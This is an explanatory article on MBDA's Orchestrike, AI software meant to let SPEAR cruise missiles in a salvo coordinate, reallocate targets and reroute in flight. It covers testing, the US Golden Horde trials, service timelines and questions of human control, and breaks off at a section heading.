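# Orchestrike: MBDA's AI for cruise missiles that coordinate in flight

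## What Orchestrike is and which missile will carry it

Orchestrike is a set of algorithms and radio links that the European missile maker MBDA is developing to let missiles exchange information and coordinate their attack in flight. With it, the missiles in a salvo, a group launched together on one mission, should be able to take over one another's targets, steer around air defences and arrive at the same moment. MBDA first showed the system in June 2023, and in July 2024 it chose SPEAR, a small jet-powered cruise missile, as the first to carry it. As of December 2026, Orchestrike is still in development and SPEAR has not yet entered service. When MBDA announced that SPEAR would carry Orchestrike, it gave no date. Nearly everything public about Orchestrike comes from MBDA's press releases and its staff's briefings to trade journalists, so most of the description below is MBDA's own.

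MBDA's missiles include the Storm Shadow cruise missile, the Exocet anti-ship missile and the Meteor air-to-air missile. Its revenue in 2025 was €5.8 billion and its order backlog €44.4 billion, according to Militarnyi's *MBDA to Scale Up Production of Aster, Storm Shadow, and Meteor* (2026). MBDA works for several European governments at once, and Orchestrike involves more than one of them. British public money helped to pay for the early work, while several of the weapons and aircraft MBDA hoped to equip with it belonged to French or Franco-German programmes.

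### What a network-enabled missile lacks

Many modern missiles are already "network-enabled", meaning they have a data link, a radio connection through which they report their status after launch and receive new orders. If an aircraft fires four of them at four targets and the crew then learns that one target has moved, the crew can send that missile a new position, give it a different target or call off its attack. But each missile communicates only with its controller. If air defences shoot down the missile heading for the most important target, the other three continue towards their original targets unless someone in the aircraft notices the loss and redirects one of them in time.

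Paul Houot, then MBDA's product line executive for tactical strike, described existing network-enabled weapons as focused on retargeting and on knowing the state of the weapon (Jennings, 2023, *MBDA Orchestrike to take network-enabled weapons ‘to next level’*). Orchestrike, by contrast, would keep the weapons and their launch aircraft in contact with one another throughout the mission, with the "intelligence" on the weapon rather than the aircraft. A link to the pilot would keep a person involved.

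In 2021 British missiles could communicate "with the launch platform but not each other," according to a government scientist quoted in Dstl's *£3.5-million investment for smarter missile systems*. Dstl, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, does research for the British armed forces. The scientist was commenting on a new project called the Co-operative Strike Weapons Technology Demonstrator.

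### The British demonstrator and MBDA's two announcements

Work on the demonstrator began in April 2021 and was planned to last just over two years, with MBDA as the industrial partner. Dstl's scientists and MBDA started with tactics, going through military scenarios to see where communication between missiles would help. The project was also meant to lay the foundations of the hardware and software, study how armed forces might use cooperating missiles, and produce a demonstration. Dstl expected part of the gain to come from a software upgrade to existing systems, so the plan did not depend on an entirely new missile. Dstl wrote that British platforms could benefit within five years if all went well. That period ended in 2026, before SPEAR had reached a front-line squadron.

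Aviation Week (2024) reported that Orchestrike's development was funded by MBDA itself and the £3.5 million demonstrator, but did not say how much MBDA contributed. It is also unclear how much of the £3.5 million MBDA received, since Dstl described the sum as an award to itself and its own scientists did some of the work. Dstl's *Weapons* page puts the seven-year contract for SPEAR at £550 million, more than 150 times the demonstrator's funding. Dstl also gave technical assurance on that contract while studying how missiles might cooperate.

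MBDA introduced the Orchestrike name at the Paris Air Show in June 2023, about when the British project was due to finish. In its press release, available as ASDNews' *Collaborative Combat Effectors Demonstration MBDA Showcases ORCHESTRIKE at Paris Air Show 2023* (2023), MBDA called Orchestrike its brand for "collaborative effectors". The industry uses "effector" for anything that delivers an effect on a target, such as a missile, a glide bomb or an expendable drone carrying a jammer. Visitors could follow a simulated raid that demonstrated avoiding air defences that appear without warning, collaborative targeting, and automatic reallocation of targets. MBDA also said it was the only European company capable of building such technology into missiles, citing "decades of expertise", a sales argument that is hard to check from outside.

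MBDA launched Orchestrike in 2023 as a capability for a whole range of weapons. On 15 July 2024, at a briefing in Stevenage a week before the Farnborough air show, the company announced that SPEAR would be the first to carry it. Greg Nunn, who spoke for MBDA's British strike business, listed its tactics as reallocating targets, synchronising arrival and re-routing around defences (Scott, 2024, *MBDA advances AI-based Orchestrike for SPEAR missile family*). Over the preceding year MBDA had refined the algorithms, worked on the link between missiles and begun to integrate both with SPEAR.

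Accounts of that briefing differ on how far the work had progressed. Hill (2024), in *Orchestrike AI unveiled for the first time on SPEAR cruise missile*, wrote that MBDA had brought the concept "to capability" within a year. MBDA's own text, carried in ASDNews' *MBDA Accelerates Deployment of AI for SPEAR Cruise Missiles* (2024), uses the more cautious "from concept towards capability", and Scott's report agrees with it. MBDA's wording is the better guide, because the company showed a simulator connected to real data-link hardware at Farnborough.

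### SPEAR

SPEAR stands for Selective Precision Effects At Range, and the British Ministry of Defence calls the missile SPEAR 3. It belongs to the 100-kilogram class, which is very small for a cruise missile. Britain is buying it mainly for the F-35B, the version of the American stealth fighter that can take off from short runways and land vertically. Barton (2026), in *MBDA's Spear starting low-rate production in 2026*, gives a published range of 100 km and describes the intended targets as mobile or difficult fixed ones. An older profile by the defence publisher Janes cites MBDA's figure of more than 140 km. The range of an air-launched missile depends partly on the height and speed of the launch aircraft. Neither figure comes with these details, so the two may not conflict.

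A small turbojet powers the missile. For most of the flight it navigates by GPS and by inertial sensors, which track its own motion. Near the target, a seeker in the nose takes over. It combines a short-wavelength radar with a sensor that homes on the reflection of a laser, which someone has to point at the target. MBDA's *2023 SPEAR datasheet* (2025) lists the functions of the two-way data link as in-flight updates, retargeting and abort. A crew can also use SPEAR without the link as a fire-and-forget weapon, launching it with a target and without sending it further instructions.

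An F-35 can carry up to eight SPEARs inside its weapon bays. Some accounts mention four, which is the number for one of the two bays, and Barton reports that an F-35B flew with four in a 2026 trial. Aviation Week noted interest in fitting SPEAR to the Eurofighter Typhoon and the Swedish Gripen. In July 2026, the American drone maker General Atomics signed a memorandum with MBDA to integrate the missile onto two uncrewed aircraft, the MQ-9B and the Gambit 6 (GA-ASI, 2026).

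SPEAR is also the name of a family of weapons. SPEAR-EW, which MBDA is developing with the Swedish company Saab, carries electronic warfare equipment to jam and deceive air defence radars while ordinary SPEARs attack. In 2025 MBDA added SPEAR GLIDE, a cheaper, shorter-range version that Shephard Media's *MBDA’s new SPEAR GLIDE munition breaks cover* (2025) describes as intended mostly for older types of fighter. MBDA promised Orchestrike for "the SPEAR family" a year before SPEAR GLIDE appeared, so the promise does not necessarily cover it.

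### Why MBDA chose it

Aviation Week called SPEAR "the obvious candidate", mainly because of its radio. MBDA designed the missile from the start to be redirected by the launch aircraft. According to Nunn, the data links already intended for SPEAR would support some of Orchestrike's first functions without new hardware, which is useful on such a small missile. A year earlier, Aviation Week's *MBDA Advancing Collaborative Technologies For Future Weapons* had identified the links as a bigger challenge than the algorithms, because small weapons are already full of electronics, guidance equipment, seeker and warhead.

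The turbojet also helps when a missile receives a new target late in its flight and is in the wrong place or pointing the wrong way. Nunn told Hill that the engine can bring the weapon into the right position after such a reallocation. A glide bomb can manoeuvre only with the height and speed it has left.

SPEAR's size and role also suit Orchestrike, though this is an inference, not something MBDA has stated. Coordination is of little use to an aircraft that carries one or two large missiles, but an F-35 with eight SPEARs can launch a whole salvo by itself. MBDA says the missile is meant to defeat and suppress air defences. Planners of such attacks have to expect some missiles to be shot down on the way, which is when the ability to take over a lost missile's target is most useful.

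The SPEARs now entering production may not be able to cooperate with one another. Nunn said that the existing hardware would support "some" initial functions and that later versions would add more. Scott described the missile-to-missile link as new and as the component that makes cooperation possible. MBDA has not said publicly which functions the first production missiles will have. The published evidence suggests that SPEAR is a network-enabled weapon for which MBDA plans Orchestrike as an upgrade. Barton's report on the missile's progress in July 2026 does not mention Orchestrike.

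### The other carriers MBDA has named

In 2023 MBDA intended to use Orchestrike on much more than SPEAR. Houot named both SPEAR and remote carriers, while Naval News' *MBDA Orchestrike* (2023) listed remote carriers, "smart gliders" and a Franco-British missile project called the Future Cruise/Anti-Ship Weapon. Aviation Week added the planned F5 upgrade of the French Rafale fighter and the future fighter from the Global Combat Air Programme, run by Britain, Italy and Japan. The company also thought it could adapt the technology from attacks on ground targets to air combat, attacks on ships, air defence and long-range missiles launched from the ground. MBDA announced no contract to put Orchestrike on any of these weapons or aircraft, and some of the programmes have since changed a great deal.

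Remote carriers, uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead of or beside a crewed fighter with sensors, jammers or warheads, have fared worst. In MBDA's plans, they would listen for threats and relay data from the smaller missiles back to the pilot. They were part of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish programme built around a new fighter. MBDA led the French work on the lighter carriers, according to the German foreign policy institute DGAP. Janes (2023) reported that MBDA's own design was a stealthy, expendable aircraft of about 400 kg that could stay in the air for an hour.

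Germany and France gave up the joint fighter in June 2026, Rinke (2026) reported for Reuters in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. Janes (2026) wrote that joint work on the other parts of the programme, including remote carriers, would continue, but there are reasons to be cautious about that. Großwald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years* confirms that work on the "combat cloud", the network meant to connect the aircraft, is continuing, but describes the remaining industrial plan as narrowed. The existing FCAS contracts also end in 2026, according to Sprenger (2026) in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*. And MBDA had said that the final size of its carrier would depend on whether it had to fit inside the weapon bay of the new fighter, which the partners will no longer build together. MBDA has since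 joined a mostly German group of companies led by Airbus that hopes to build a replacement, according to an AFP report in Space War, *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*.

The Future Cruise/Anti-Ship Weapon is faring better, though it is late. MBDA renamed it Stratus in September 2025, and it now consists of two missiles, a stealthy subsonic one (Stratus LO) and a supersonic one (Stratus RS), as Scott (2025) explained in *FC/ASW becomes Stratus, as low observable missile design breaks cover*. In March 2026, MBDA's chief executive, Eric Béranger, told the press he expected full development to begin imminently, according to Naval News' *STRATUS program to enter development phase imminently* (2026). FW MAG's *One year on the “entente industrielle” over missiles for UK and France* (2026) notes that this phase had already been delayed repeatedly. In November MBDA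 was still waiting for a French development contract for the supersonic missile, Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *MBDA’s high-speed strike missile to have range ‘far’ exceeding Exocet*. Béranger did not mention Orchestrike in the remarks on Stratus that Naval News reported.

The Rafale F5 is also still planned. Jennings (2026) reports in *France confirms Stratus RS as future SEAD weapon for Rafale* that an April 2026 update to France's military spending law confirmed that the aircraft will use Stratus RS against air defences from the early 2030s. Orchestrike could therefore still reach French squadrons on the Rafale, but only if MBDA fits it to Stratus or another missile the aircraft carries. The British, Italian and Japanese fighter is also still meant to carry Stratus. The status of SmartGlider, the family of glide bombs that MBDA mentioned in 2023, is unclear as of late 2026.

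MBDA named air combat, air defence and ground-launched strikes as missions for Orchestrike, but did not name a particular weapon for any of them. In its 2024 press release, the company was even less specific, saying only that Orchestrike "can be extended" to other munitions with suitable data links. Asked whether those might include other companies' weapons, Nunn told Hill that MBDA had not fully explored the idea, but that it might be possible if a customer required it.

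## How missiles in a salvo share data and change targets

Orchestrike needs three radio links on any weapon that carries it. Each missile uses them to exchange data with the rest of its salvo, the aircraft that launched it, and "third parties" elsewhere on the network. The missiles need this data for MBDA's three tactics, in which they reallocate targets, synchronise their arrival and reroute around air defences.

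### The three links

SPEAR already has a data link to the aircraft. The aircraft can use it to coordinate a salvo centrally, by collecting every missile's report and sending each one its orders. Orchestrike adds a link between the missiles themselves, which they would use to share their status and position, Aviation Week reported in 2023. A salvo could then, in principle, keep adjusting its attack while the aircraft was out of contact.

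Third parties are the least clearly defined of the three. Nunn wanted data to pass among all the "nodes" in a strike, according to Scott, but MBDA has not listed them. They could include remote carriers that listen for radars. *It's Good for Missiles to Talk* (2022), a call for research proposals from the British government's Defence and Security Accelerator, suggests another use for data that arrives after launch. If civilians entered the target area, cooperating missiles could pass on the warning and abort the attack under a human operator's authority.

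Britain is also developing AIM, a new common messaging standard for such networks. Dstl (2026) reported that one operator used it to control sensors, uncrewed vehicles and ground-launched missiles together in a trial in Texas in March 2026. AIM is separate from Orchestrike, and neither Dstl nor MBDA has announced a connection between them.

### From retargeting to reallocation

A pilot can already retarget a SPEAR by hand, which is manageable with one or two missiles. Retargeting eight from a single-seat F-35 near enemy air defences could take longer than the missiles have left to fly.

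When a missile is lost, software on the missiles detects the loss and works out which missile should go to which target. MBDA has described the pilot's role in this in different ways. In 2023 Houot compared the pilot to the conductor of an orchestra, who makes the big decisions while the algorithms supply options. Oliver (2024), in *MBDA's advanced AI enabled missile simulator*, wrote that surviving missiles would be "automatically re-routed". MBDA has not made clear whether a pilot must approve each change.

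Planners rank the targets before take-off. In the version Oliver saw, the most important of four targets had a value of 5 and the least important a value of 1. Each missile receives one target. Each missile also runs its own copy of the algorithm, so the salvo should not depend on a lead missile that the enemy could shoot down.

If air defences destroy the missile heading for the most valuable target, the others detect the loss and one with a less valuable target takes over. The salvo has no spare missile, so one target then goes unattacked. MBDA has not said how the remaining missiles confirm a loss or which of them changes course. The missile assigned to the least valuable target could switch directly to the most valuable one, or each missile could switch to the target one place higher in value. Either way, the least valuable target is left unattacked.

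The target list is meant to stay within limits the operator has set. According to Aviation Week, MBDA said in 2024 that the system would not seek out new targets. That is narrower than the 2023 description in Naval News, in which the missiles were supposed to revise their priorities if they detected new high-value targets on the way.

MBDA's Nunn told Hill that a missile could switch targets about 20 seconds before reaching its target, and Oliver's report adds "or even less". At an assumed speed of 250 metres per second, a missile flies 5 kilometres in 20 seconds, so the new target would have to be fairly close to the old one and in a direction the missile could still turn towards. Neither report says how far apart the targets were or whether the figure came from a simulation, so it is best read as a favourable case.

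### A worked example

MBDA used its 2023 demonstrator to compare a connected salvo with an unconnected one, but its announcement, carried by ASDNews, included no figures for the difference.

Four missiles fly towards four targets worth 5, 3, 2 and 1. Each missile has a 0.7 chance of surviving the air defences, independently of the others, and any missile that survives hits its target. Under fixed assignment, every missile keeps the target it started with. Under ideal reallocation, all losses happen early and every message gets through. The survivors then take the most valuable targets, one each.

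| | Fixed assignment | Ideal reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the target worth 5 | 70% | 99.2% |
| Chance of hitting the target worth 3 | 70% | 91.6% |
| Chance of hitting the target worth 2 | 70% | 65.2% |
| Chance of hitting the target worth 1 | 70% | 24.0% |
| Expected number of hits | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Expected value of targets hit | 7.7 | 9.25 |

With fixed assignment, the expected value is 0.7 × (5 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 7.7. With reallocation, the target worth 5 escapes only if the defences destroy all four missiles, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. The target worth 3 is hit if at least two missiles survive, the target worth 2 if at least three survive, and the target worth 1 only if all four survive.

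The expected number of hits stays at 2.8 because reallocation doesn't make missiles more likely to survive. It moves hits from less valuable targets to more valuable ones, so it would have no benefit if all four targets were worth the same.

Assigning one missile to each target is also a rather weak baseline. A planner who expected losses could send two missiles to the top target from the start and leave out the target worth 1. That gives a 91% chance of hitting the top target and an expected value of 8.05, with no communication between missiles. Ideal reallocation beats this plan by 1.2 points, compared with 1.55 for one missile per target. Still, without reallocation, planners who wanted a 99.2% chance of hitting the top target would have to aim all four missiles at it and give up the rest. This supports MBDA's argument, reported by Aviation Week, that a campaign might need fewer weapons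 or sorties, at least where a few targets matter much more than the others.

The gain from reallocation also depends on when missiles are lost. If every loss comes after the last moment at which a missile can switch targets, the top target's chance of being hit falls back to 70% and the expected value to 7.7. If the risk is instead the same before and after that moment, each missile has about an 84% chance of surviving each stage. Reallocation with one missile per target then raises the top target's chance of being hit to 83.6% and the expected value to 8.52, achieving a little over half of the ideal gain. Defences close around the target shoot late, so they are the hardest case for Orchestrike.

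Failed messages have a similar effect. If the network works perfectly on half of all raids and not at all on the other half, the expected value is about 8.48. A partial failure can be worse than no communication. Suppose all four missiles are intact, but the one heading for the top target loses its radio. If the others treat it as destroyed and one of them takes its place, two missiles hit the same target and the target worth 1 is not hit. The salvo scores 10, but it would have scored 11 with no communication.

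Weapons with a working radio link can still fail to change targets. In December 2020 the US Air Force dropped two modified glide bombs that could communicate, as part of a project called Golden Horde. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the bombs made contact and together identified the two highest-priority targets. But incorrectly loaded software kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, and both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

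### Arriving together and avoiding defences

MBDA's other two tactics are meant to raise each missile's chance of survival above 0.7. If they raised it to 0.8, the expected number of hits would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. The expected value would be 8.8 with fixed assignment and 9.96 with ideal reallocation.

Missiles that arrive within seconds of each other are harder to stop than those that arrive one by one, because a defending battery can track and shoot at only so many at once. Planners can synchronise the arrivals before launch by giving each missile a route and an arrival time. If one missile then has to make a detour, communication lets the others slow down or take longer routes to match its new arrival time, provided they have enough fuel.

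Rerouting helps the missiles avoid defences that the planners did not know about. If one missile detects a radar, rerouting could keep the rest of the salvo out of the radar's range. Shephard's *MBDA aims to overcome complex air defence challenges with Orchestrike* (2023) describes a demonstration that year in which a new air defence site appeared on the flight path and the system offered the operator new ways to proceed. Naval News reported that the missiles could also change formation, either spreading out or flying so close together that they looked like a single object on radar.

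The tactics can interfere with each other, although MBDA has not discussed this publicly. A detour uses fuel and time that a missile might later need to reach a different target. Synchronised arrival also makes it harder to reassign targets. If all the missiles are within 20 seconds of impact when one is lost, none has time to take over its target. A staggered salvo would still have missiles further back that could take over, but the defenders could engage it a few missiles at a time.

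### What the learning is for

Houot told Jennings in 2023 that MBDA uses "AI with deep reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a score for each result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. "Deep" means that the software is a neural network with many layers. The network uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn inputs, such as the positions of missiles and radars, into a choice. Engineers decide what earns a high score, but they do not write the rules that the network follows.

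Reassignment by rank needs none of this. In the example above, a fixed rule that gives the surviving missiles the most valuable targets, one each, produces the ideal result. Golden Horde used prepared behaviours too. AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* (2020) calls them "plays", as in American football, and the weapons switch each one on or off when predefined conditions apply. Janes reported that the US Air Force wanted the weapons to regroup and reprioritise their targets after losses, which is very close to what MBDA describes. AFRL says the bombs could also handle arrival times.

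Learning would make more sense for routes and formations, because the best choice depends on how several radars and launchers respond, and a short list of rules may not cover every case. Whether MBDA uses it there is a guess. The company has not said what the learned part decides, how it was trained or how anyone verifies it. MBDA's July 2024 press release, in ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024), mentions only "AI algorithms".

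Whether Orchestrike follows fixed rules or uses a trained network affects how much testing it needs. An engineer can read a fixed rule and check what it will do in each situation it covers, but a trained network has no such rules to read. Good results in a simulation may also depend on simulated radars that behave differently from real ones. For AI-enabled systems in general, the US Department of Defense (2025) advises involving testers from the start of development and supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to establish how a system behaves.

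The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) makes reliability one of the principles for the ministry's development and use of AI, and would presumably apply to Orchestrike on British SPEARs. MBDA advertises that it can bring capabilities into service quickly and then update them in stages. If an update retrained the network, the earlier test results might no longer hold.

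### The data-link problem

MBDA regards the radio as a harder problem than the algorithms. The radio has to keep the missiles in constant communication "even in a constrained electromagnetic environment", Aviation Week wrote in 2023. The most obvious constraint is jamming, in which an enemy transmits noise on the frequencies the missiles use, so a receiver has to pick out a weak signal from stronger noise. The problem tends to get worse during an attack, because the missiles fly away from their own aircraft and towards the jammers.

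SPEAR is small and crowded, with little room for a bigger antenna or power supply. A hill or the horizon can also block the direct signal path to the aircraft. MBDA wanted to use remote carriers as relays, and these might have reached the fighter by satellite, but their future is now uncertain and SPEAR may have to operate without them.

Shorter messages need less capacity and are more likely to get through a poor connection, so Dstl designed AIM around them. AIM sends messages only to the systems that need them. The British government was still looking for ideas after its demonstrator with MBDA was due to end. In *It's Good for Missiles to Talk (Phase 2)*, last updated in January 2024, DASA asked companies to develop technologies for cooperative missiles and to show how future systems could incorporate them.

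Missiles in the same salvo can be much closer to one another than to their aircraft, so they might still be able to exchange data after losing contact with the pilot. They could then technically still change targets, but nobody could supervise them. MBDA has not said whether they would do so or keep to the last plan the pilot gave them.

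## What has been tested, in simulation and in flight

MBDA has demonstrated Orchestrike in public twice, both times in a simulator. SPEAR missiles have also flown, but no published account describes two of them cooperating in the air. In a pure software simulation, the missiles, radars and radio links are all computer models. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers replace some of the models with real equipment, such as a radio, to check whether it behaves as they assumed. Only a flight test shows whether the radio, computer and airframe work together on a missile that is moving fast and turning.

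### The two simulators

In the simulation at the 2023 Paris Air Show, a group of missiles attacked an airfield protected by several long-range and short-range air defence systems. The missiles picked the route with the best estimated chance of survival, and adjusted their formation and target list to the situation. Naval News described this as a true simulation, not a film or recorded scenario, running on "fully operational algorithms" from MBDA's technology demonstrator.

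The Paris demonstration is decent evidence that the algorithms existed in 2023 and could react to events as a raid unfolded. Because the air defences were simulated, it isn't evidence that the algorithms' choices would work against real ones. Accounts of the demonstration also mention no real radios, and a programmer can set how fast and reliable simulated messages are.

MBDA spent the following year on simulation, modelling and experiments at its Digital Battlespace Facility in Stevenage, Nunn told Scott. The simulator at Farnborough in July 2024 contained four missile models that exchanged messages through real data-link hardware, according to Oliver. The hardware made the simulation more realistic. A real link has limited capacity and takes time to deliver a message, so the simulator could reveal messages that were too long or arrived too late. But it could not test whether the link would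 work over several kilometres or through jamming unless engineers imitated those conditions, and MBDA has not said that they did.

MBDA has published no success rate for either simulator, and no figures comparing a coordinated salvo with an uncoordinated one. A single raid is weak evidence of how much coordination helps. In the earlier example with four missiles, each with a 70% chance of survival, even ideal reallocation makes no difference in about 41% of raids, because all four missiles survive, none does, or the losses fall on the missiles with the least valuable targets. A demonstration in which the defences shoot down the most important missile shows Orchestrike at its best. A fairer test would run the same raid many times with and without communication, and vary the defences. This is easy to do in a simulator, so MBDA may well have such figures and keep them private.

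### SPEAR's test firings

SPEAR made its first guided flight against a target at the Vidsel range in Sweden, and the British government announced the result in November 2024. A Typhoon operated by BAE Systems released the missile at high altitude and high speed. The missile carried a telemetry unit, which sends back measurements, instead of a live warhead, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Cruise missile of the future completes firing*. *SPEAR missile bound for F-35B achieves firing milestone*, published by the ministry's procurement agency, DE&S, explains that the missile followed waypoints the test team had chosen in advance, mapped the target area with its radar seeker and used the image to find the target. FlightGlobal described an MBDA picture of the missile just before it hit a tank.

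More firings followed in the summer of 2025. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cruise Missiles* (2025), the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that they "built on the success and evidence gathered" in 2024. He did not say how many missiles took part, what they hit or whether any were in the air at the same time.

None of these firings is known to have tested Orchestrike. A lone missile has no other missiles to coordinate with, and a SPEAR would follow preset waypoints even without Orchestrike. The firings do show that the missile can fly, navigate and find a target, which Orchestrike depends on. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an Orchestrike flight trial or a contract to put it into service.

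The F-35B trials are at an earlier stage. In early 2026 an F-35B flew from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland with four inert SPEARs in one weapon bay, and brought them back. This first flight came four years later than originally planned, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35B conducts flight test with British SPEAR mini-cruise missile* (2026). The next steps are jettison trials, which check that the missile separates safely from the aircraft, and the first trials of mission systems integration, which connects the missile to the aircraft's computers. Orchestrike will presumably need that connection too, since MBDA wants the pilot to work with the missiles after launch.

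In July MBDA told Barton it wanted SPEAR certified for integration onto British F-35Bs by the end of 2026, so that full testing could start. John McCullagh, who works in business development at MBDA, said a first flight on a British F-35 would be to gather data. MBDA is therefore still testing the basic combination of aircraft and missile.

### Production and the date of service

Production of SPEAR is further ahead than the work on the F-35. MBDA began building the missile at a low rate in 2026 and plans to deliver the first operational ones in early 2027, according to Aviation Defence Universe's preview of the Farnborough show (2026). The preview describes SPEAR as moving from testing to operational readiness but does not mention Orchestrike.

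The official target is to field SPEAR on the F-35 from the 2028-29 financial year, which begins in April 2028. Pollard gave this date in April 2026, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Cruise Missiles* (2026). A formal review of the programme was still awaiting approval at the time.

The target probably warrants caution. SPEAR was originally due in 2025, and the ministry later moved the date to the end of 2028, according to UK Defence Journal's *Delayed SPEAR 3 review note set for imminent submission* (2026). In May 2025 another minister, Maria Eagle, estimated the early 2030s and told Parliament that all dates were "draft and of low confidence" until the review was approved (Parallel Parliament, *F-35 Aircraft*, 2025). The National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog, also gave the early 2030s for the full capability in *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025). The 2026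 target could be a real improvement or just the 2028 date again. *SPEAR 3 flies on F-35B for first time* (Jennings, 2026) still gave the early 2030s a month after Pollard's answer.

Much of SPEAR's delay comes from the F-35. New weapons have to wait for Block 4, a large American-led upgrade of the aircraft's software that is itself late. UK Defence Journal reported that Britain has approved the purchase of StormBreaker, an American glide bomb, to fill the gap. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) still sets aside £460 million for SPEAR over the four financial years to March 2030.

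Pollard has also promised a series of upgrades once SPEAR is in service, but their contents are classified. Orchestrike could be one of them. If so, the ministry might not announce it, so the lack of public news is weaker evidence of slow progress than it would be for a civilian product.

### Golden Horde

The US Air Force has already dropped cooperating weapons from aircraft in its Golden Horde programme, which used the Small Diameter Bomb, a Boeing glide bomb from its existing inventory. Engineers added a radio, a processor for the cooperation algorithms, and a seeker that could home in on a GPS jammer. Mission planners loaded rules of engagement and target priorities onto the bombs before take-off.

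The Air Force held three tests, each with more bombs than the last. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021) describes the second test, and its *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) describes the third.

| Date | Bombs | New in this test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
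| 15 December 2020 | 2 | Communication and choice of targets in flight | Bombs chose targets but could not steer to them |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | Arrival at coordinated times | Bombs divided several targets among themselves and hit them |
| 25 May 2021 | 6, from two aircraft | A new target sent from the ground; two bombs timed to hit one target together | All three test objectives met |

In the first test, each bomb kept its original flight path because the team had loaded flight software that could not accept a new one from the processor running the cooperation algorithms. The laboratory's commander, Heather Pringle, explained the fault in Defense News' *US Air Force’s ‘Golden Horde’ swarming munitions program to get second chance* (2021). The test still met nine of its 13 objectives.

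This failure is relevant to Orchestrike because the radio and the algorithms both worked, and the fault lay in the connection between the new processor and the rest of the bomb. A simulator like the one at Farnborough would catch such a fault only if it included the missile's real navigation system and flight software, and descriptions of that simulator do not mention either. The American team fixed the software and checked it in hardware-in-the-loop simulations before the second test. After the third test, Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* reported that the weapons had worked as designed and guided to their targets.

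Golden Horde is good evidence that small weapons can divide targets among themselves in flight and coordinate their arrival. It is much weaker evidence for the tactic MBDA emphasises most, in which one weapon takes over the target of another that has been shot down, because the laboratory's accounts do not describe a bomb doing this. They also do not mention any attempt to jam the radio link between the bombs. The first test did include a GPS jammer, but as a possible target.

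The Air Force did not put the technology into service on this bomb. AFRL wrote after the first test that it did not intend to, and that it hoped to use what it learned in other weapons. AFRL also cancelled planned flights of a cooperating version of the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, and with them a test combining decoys and bombs. The money and effort moved to Colosseum, a test environment that combines simulated weapons with real hardware and small drones. Pringle argued that a digital approach would allow more testing of different cooperative technologies and make it easier to move software from one weapon to another.

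### Will SPEAR be the first?

MBDA announced in 2024 that the SPEAR family would be, in Oliver's words, "the first cruise missiles to feature AI-enhanced collaboration". SPEAR would not be the first weapon of any kind to coordinate an attack in flight, because American bombs did so under Golden Horde in February 2021, two months before work on the British demonstrator began. Those bombs were unpowered and never entered service, so they do not contradict MBDA's claim.

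The words "AI-enhanced" narrow the claim further. Golden Horde's weapons chose from prepared plays, which MBDA could argue is not AI in its sense. But the role of machine learning in Orchestrike is unclear, so it is hard to say how the two differ. The claim is also a prediction. SPEAR is due on the F-35 in 2028 at the earliest and Orchestrike has no public date, so another country has years to field a cooperating cruise missile first. If one did, it might not become public, because armed forces rarely publish how their missiles communicate.

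### The 2021 forecast

In July 2021, Dstl forecast that missiles would cooperate within five years. Shephard Media compared the British project to Golden Horde, whose last bombs were dropped a few weeks earlier. By July 2026, MBDA was only starting low-rate production of SPEAR, and no British missile was publicly known to cooperate with another in flight.

A more generous reading would count the five years from about mid-2023, when the demonstrator was due to finish. That moves the deadline to mid-2028, only a few months into the financial year in which the ministry hopes to field SPEAR. The forecast would then come true only if SPEAR entered service in those few months with Orchestrike already working, or if another missile entered service with Orchestrike before the deadline.

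The forecast depended on a successful demonstration, and neither Dstl nor MBDA appears to have published the result of one. The missed date is also weak evidence of the algorithms' quality, because the F-35's software would have delayed SPEAR even if Orchestrike had been ready. The forecast probably underestimated how much development remained for what DASA described in its 2022 call for proposals as "a new category of missile".

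The American programme progressed faster. Its main contractor for the bombs won a $100 million contract in 2019, and six cooperating bombs flew in 2021. But that contract was worth about twenty times the British demonstrator's budget, and the Americans started with a bomb already in service.

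## Human control and the definition of an autonomous weapon

MBDA has promised since 2023 that a person will keep control of missiles using Orchestrike, but its descriptions of that control are inconsistent. They also leave unclear whether a SPEAR with Orchestrike would be an autonomous weapon, broadly one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

### What MBDA has said about the pilot's role

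"We always have the human-in-the-loop," Houot told Jennings in 2023. Strictly, the phrase means a person approves each action before it happens. Houot's comparison of the pilot to a conductor fits that meaning fairly well. According to Aviation Week, the conductor would usually be the raid's lead pilot.

Naval News gave a different impression of the system in its coverage of the same show. It wrote that the missiles would revise their priorities in flight and "autonomously strike high value targets in priority". It did not mention a pilot approving either step.

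The 2024 statements are also hard to reconcile. MBDA promised in a press release, carried by ASDNews, to keep "a human operator in the loop". Oliver wrote "a human operator, or third parties", so the person in control might not be the pilot. But Oliver also described automatic re-routing, which would seem to need nobody's approval. Airforce Technology (2024) reported both the promise of an operator in the loop and reallocation about 20 seconds before impact, which leaves little time for human approval.

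MBDA's most precise commitment is that the missiles will operate only within the boundaries of operator input. *MBDA To Add Orchestrike Artificial Intelligence to Spear Missiles* (Donald, 2024) also reports this commitment. MBDA's promise in Aviation Week that the missiles will not seek new targets is consistent with this limit. MBDA may have cut back the design since 2023, or Naval News may have described an ambition for later weapons. A missile that reported a new target to the pilot without attacking it would fit both accounts. The 2024 statements are the better guide to SPEAR because they are more recent and are specifically about that missile.

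### Approval, veto and limits set before launch

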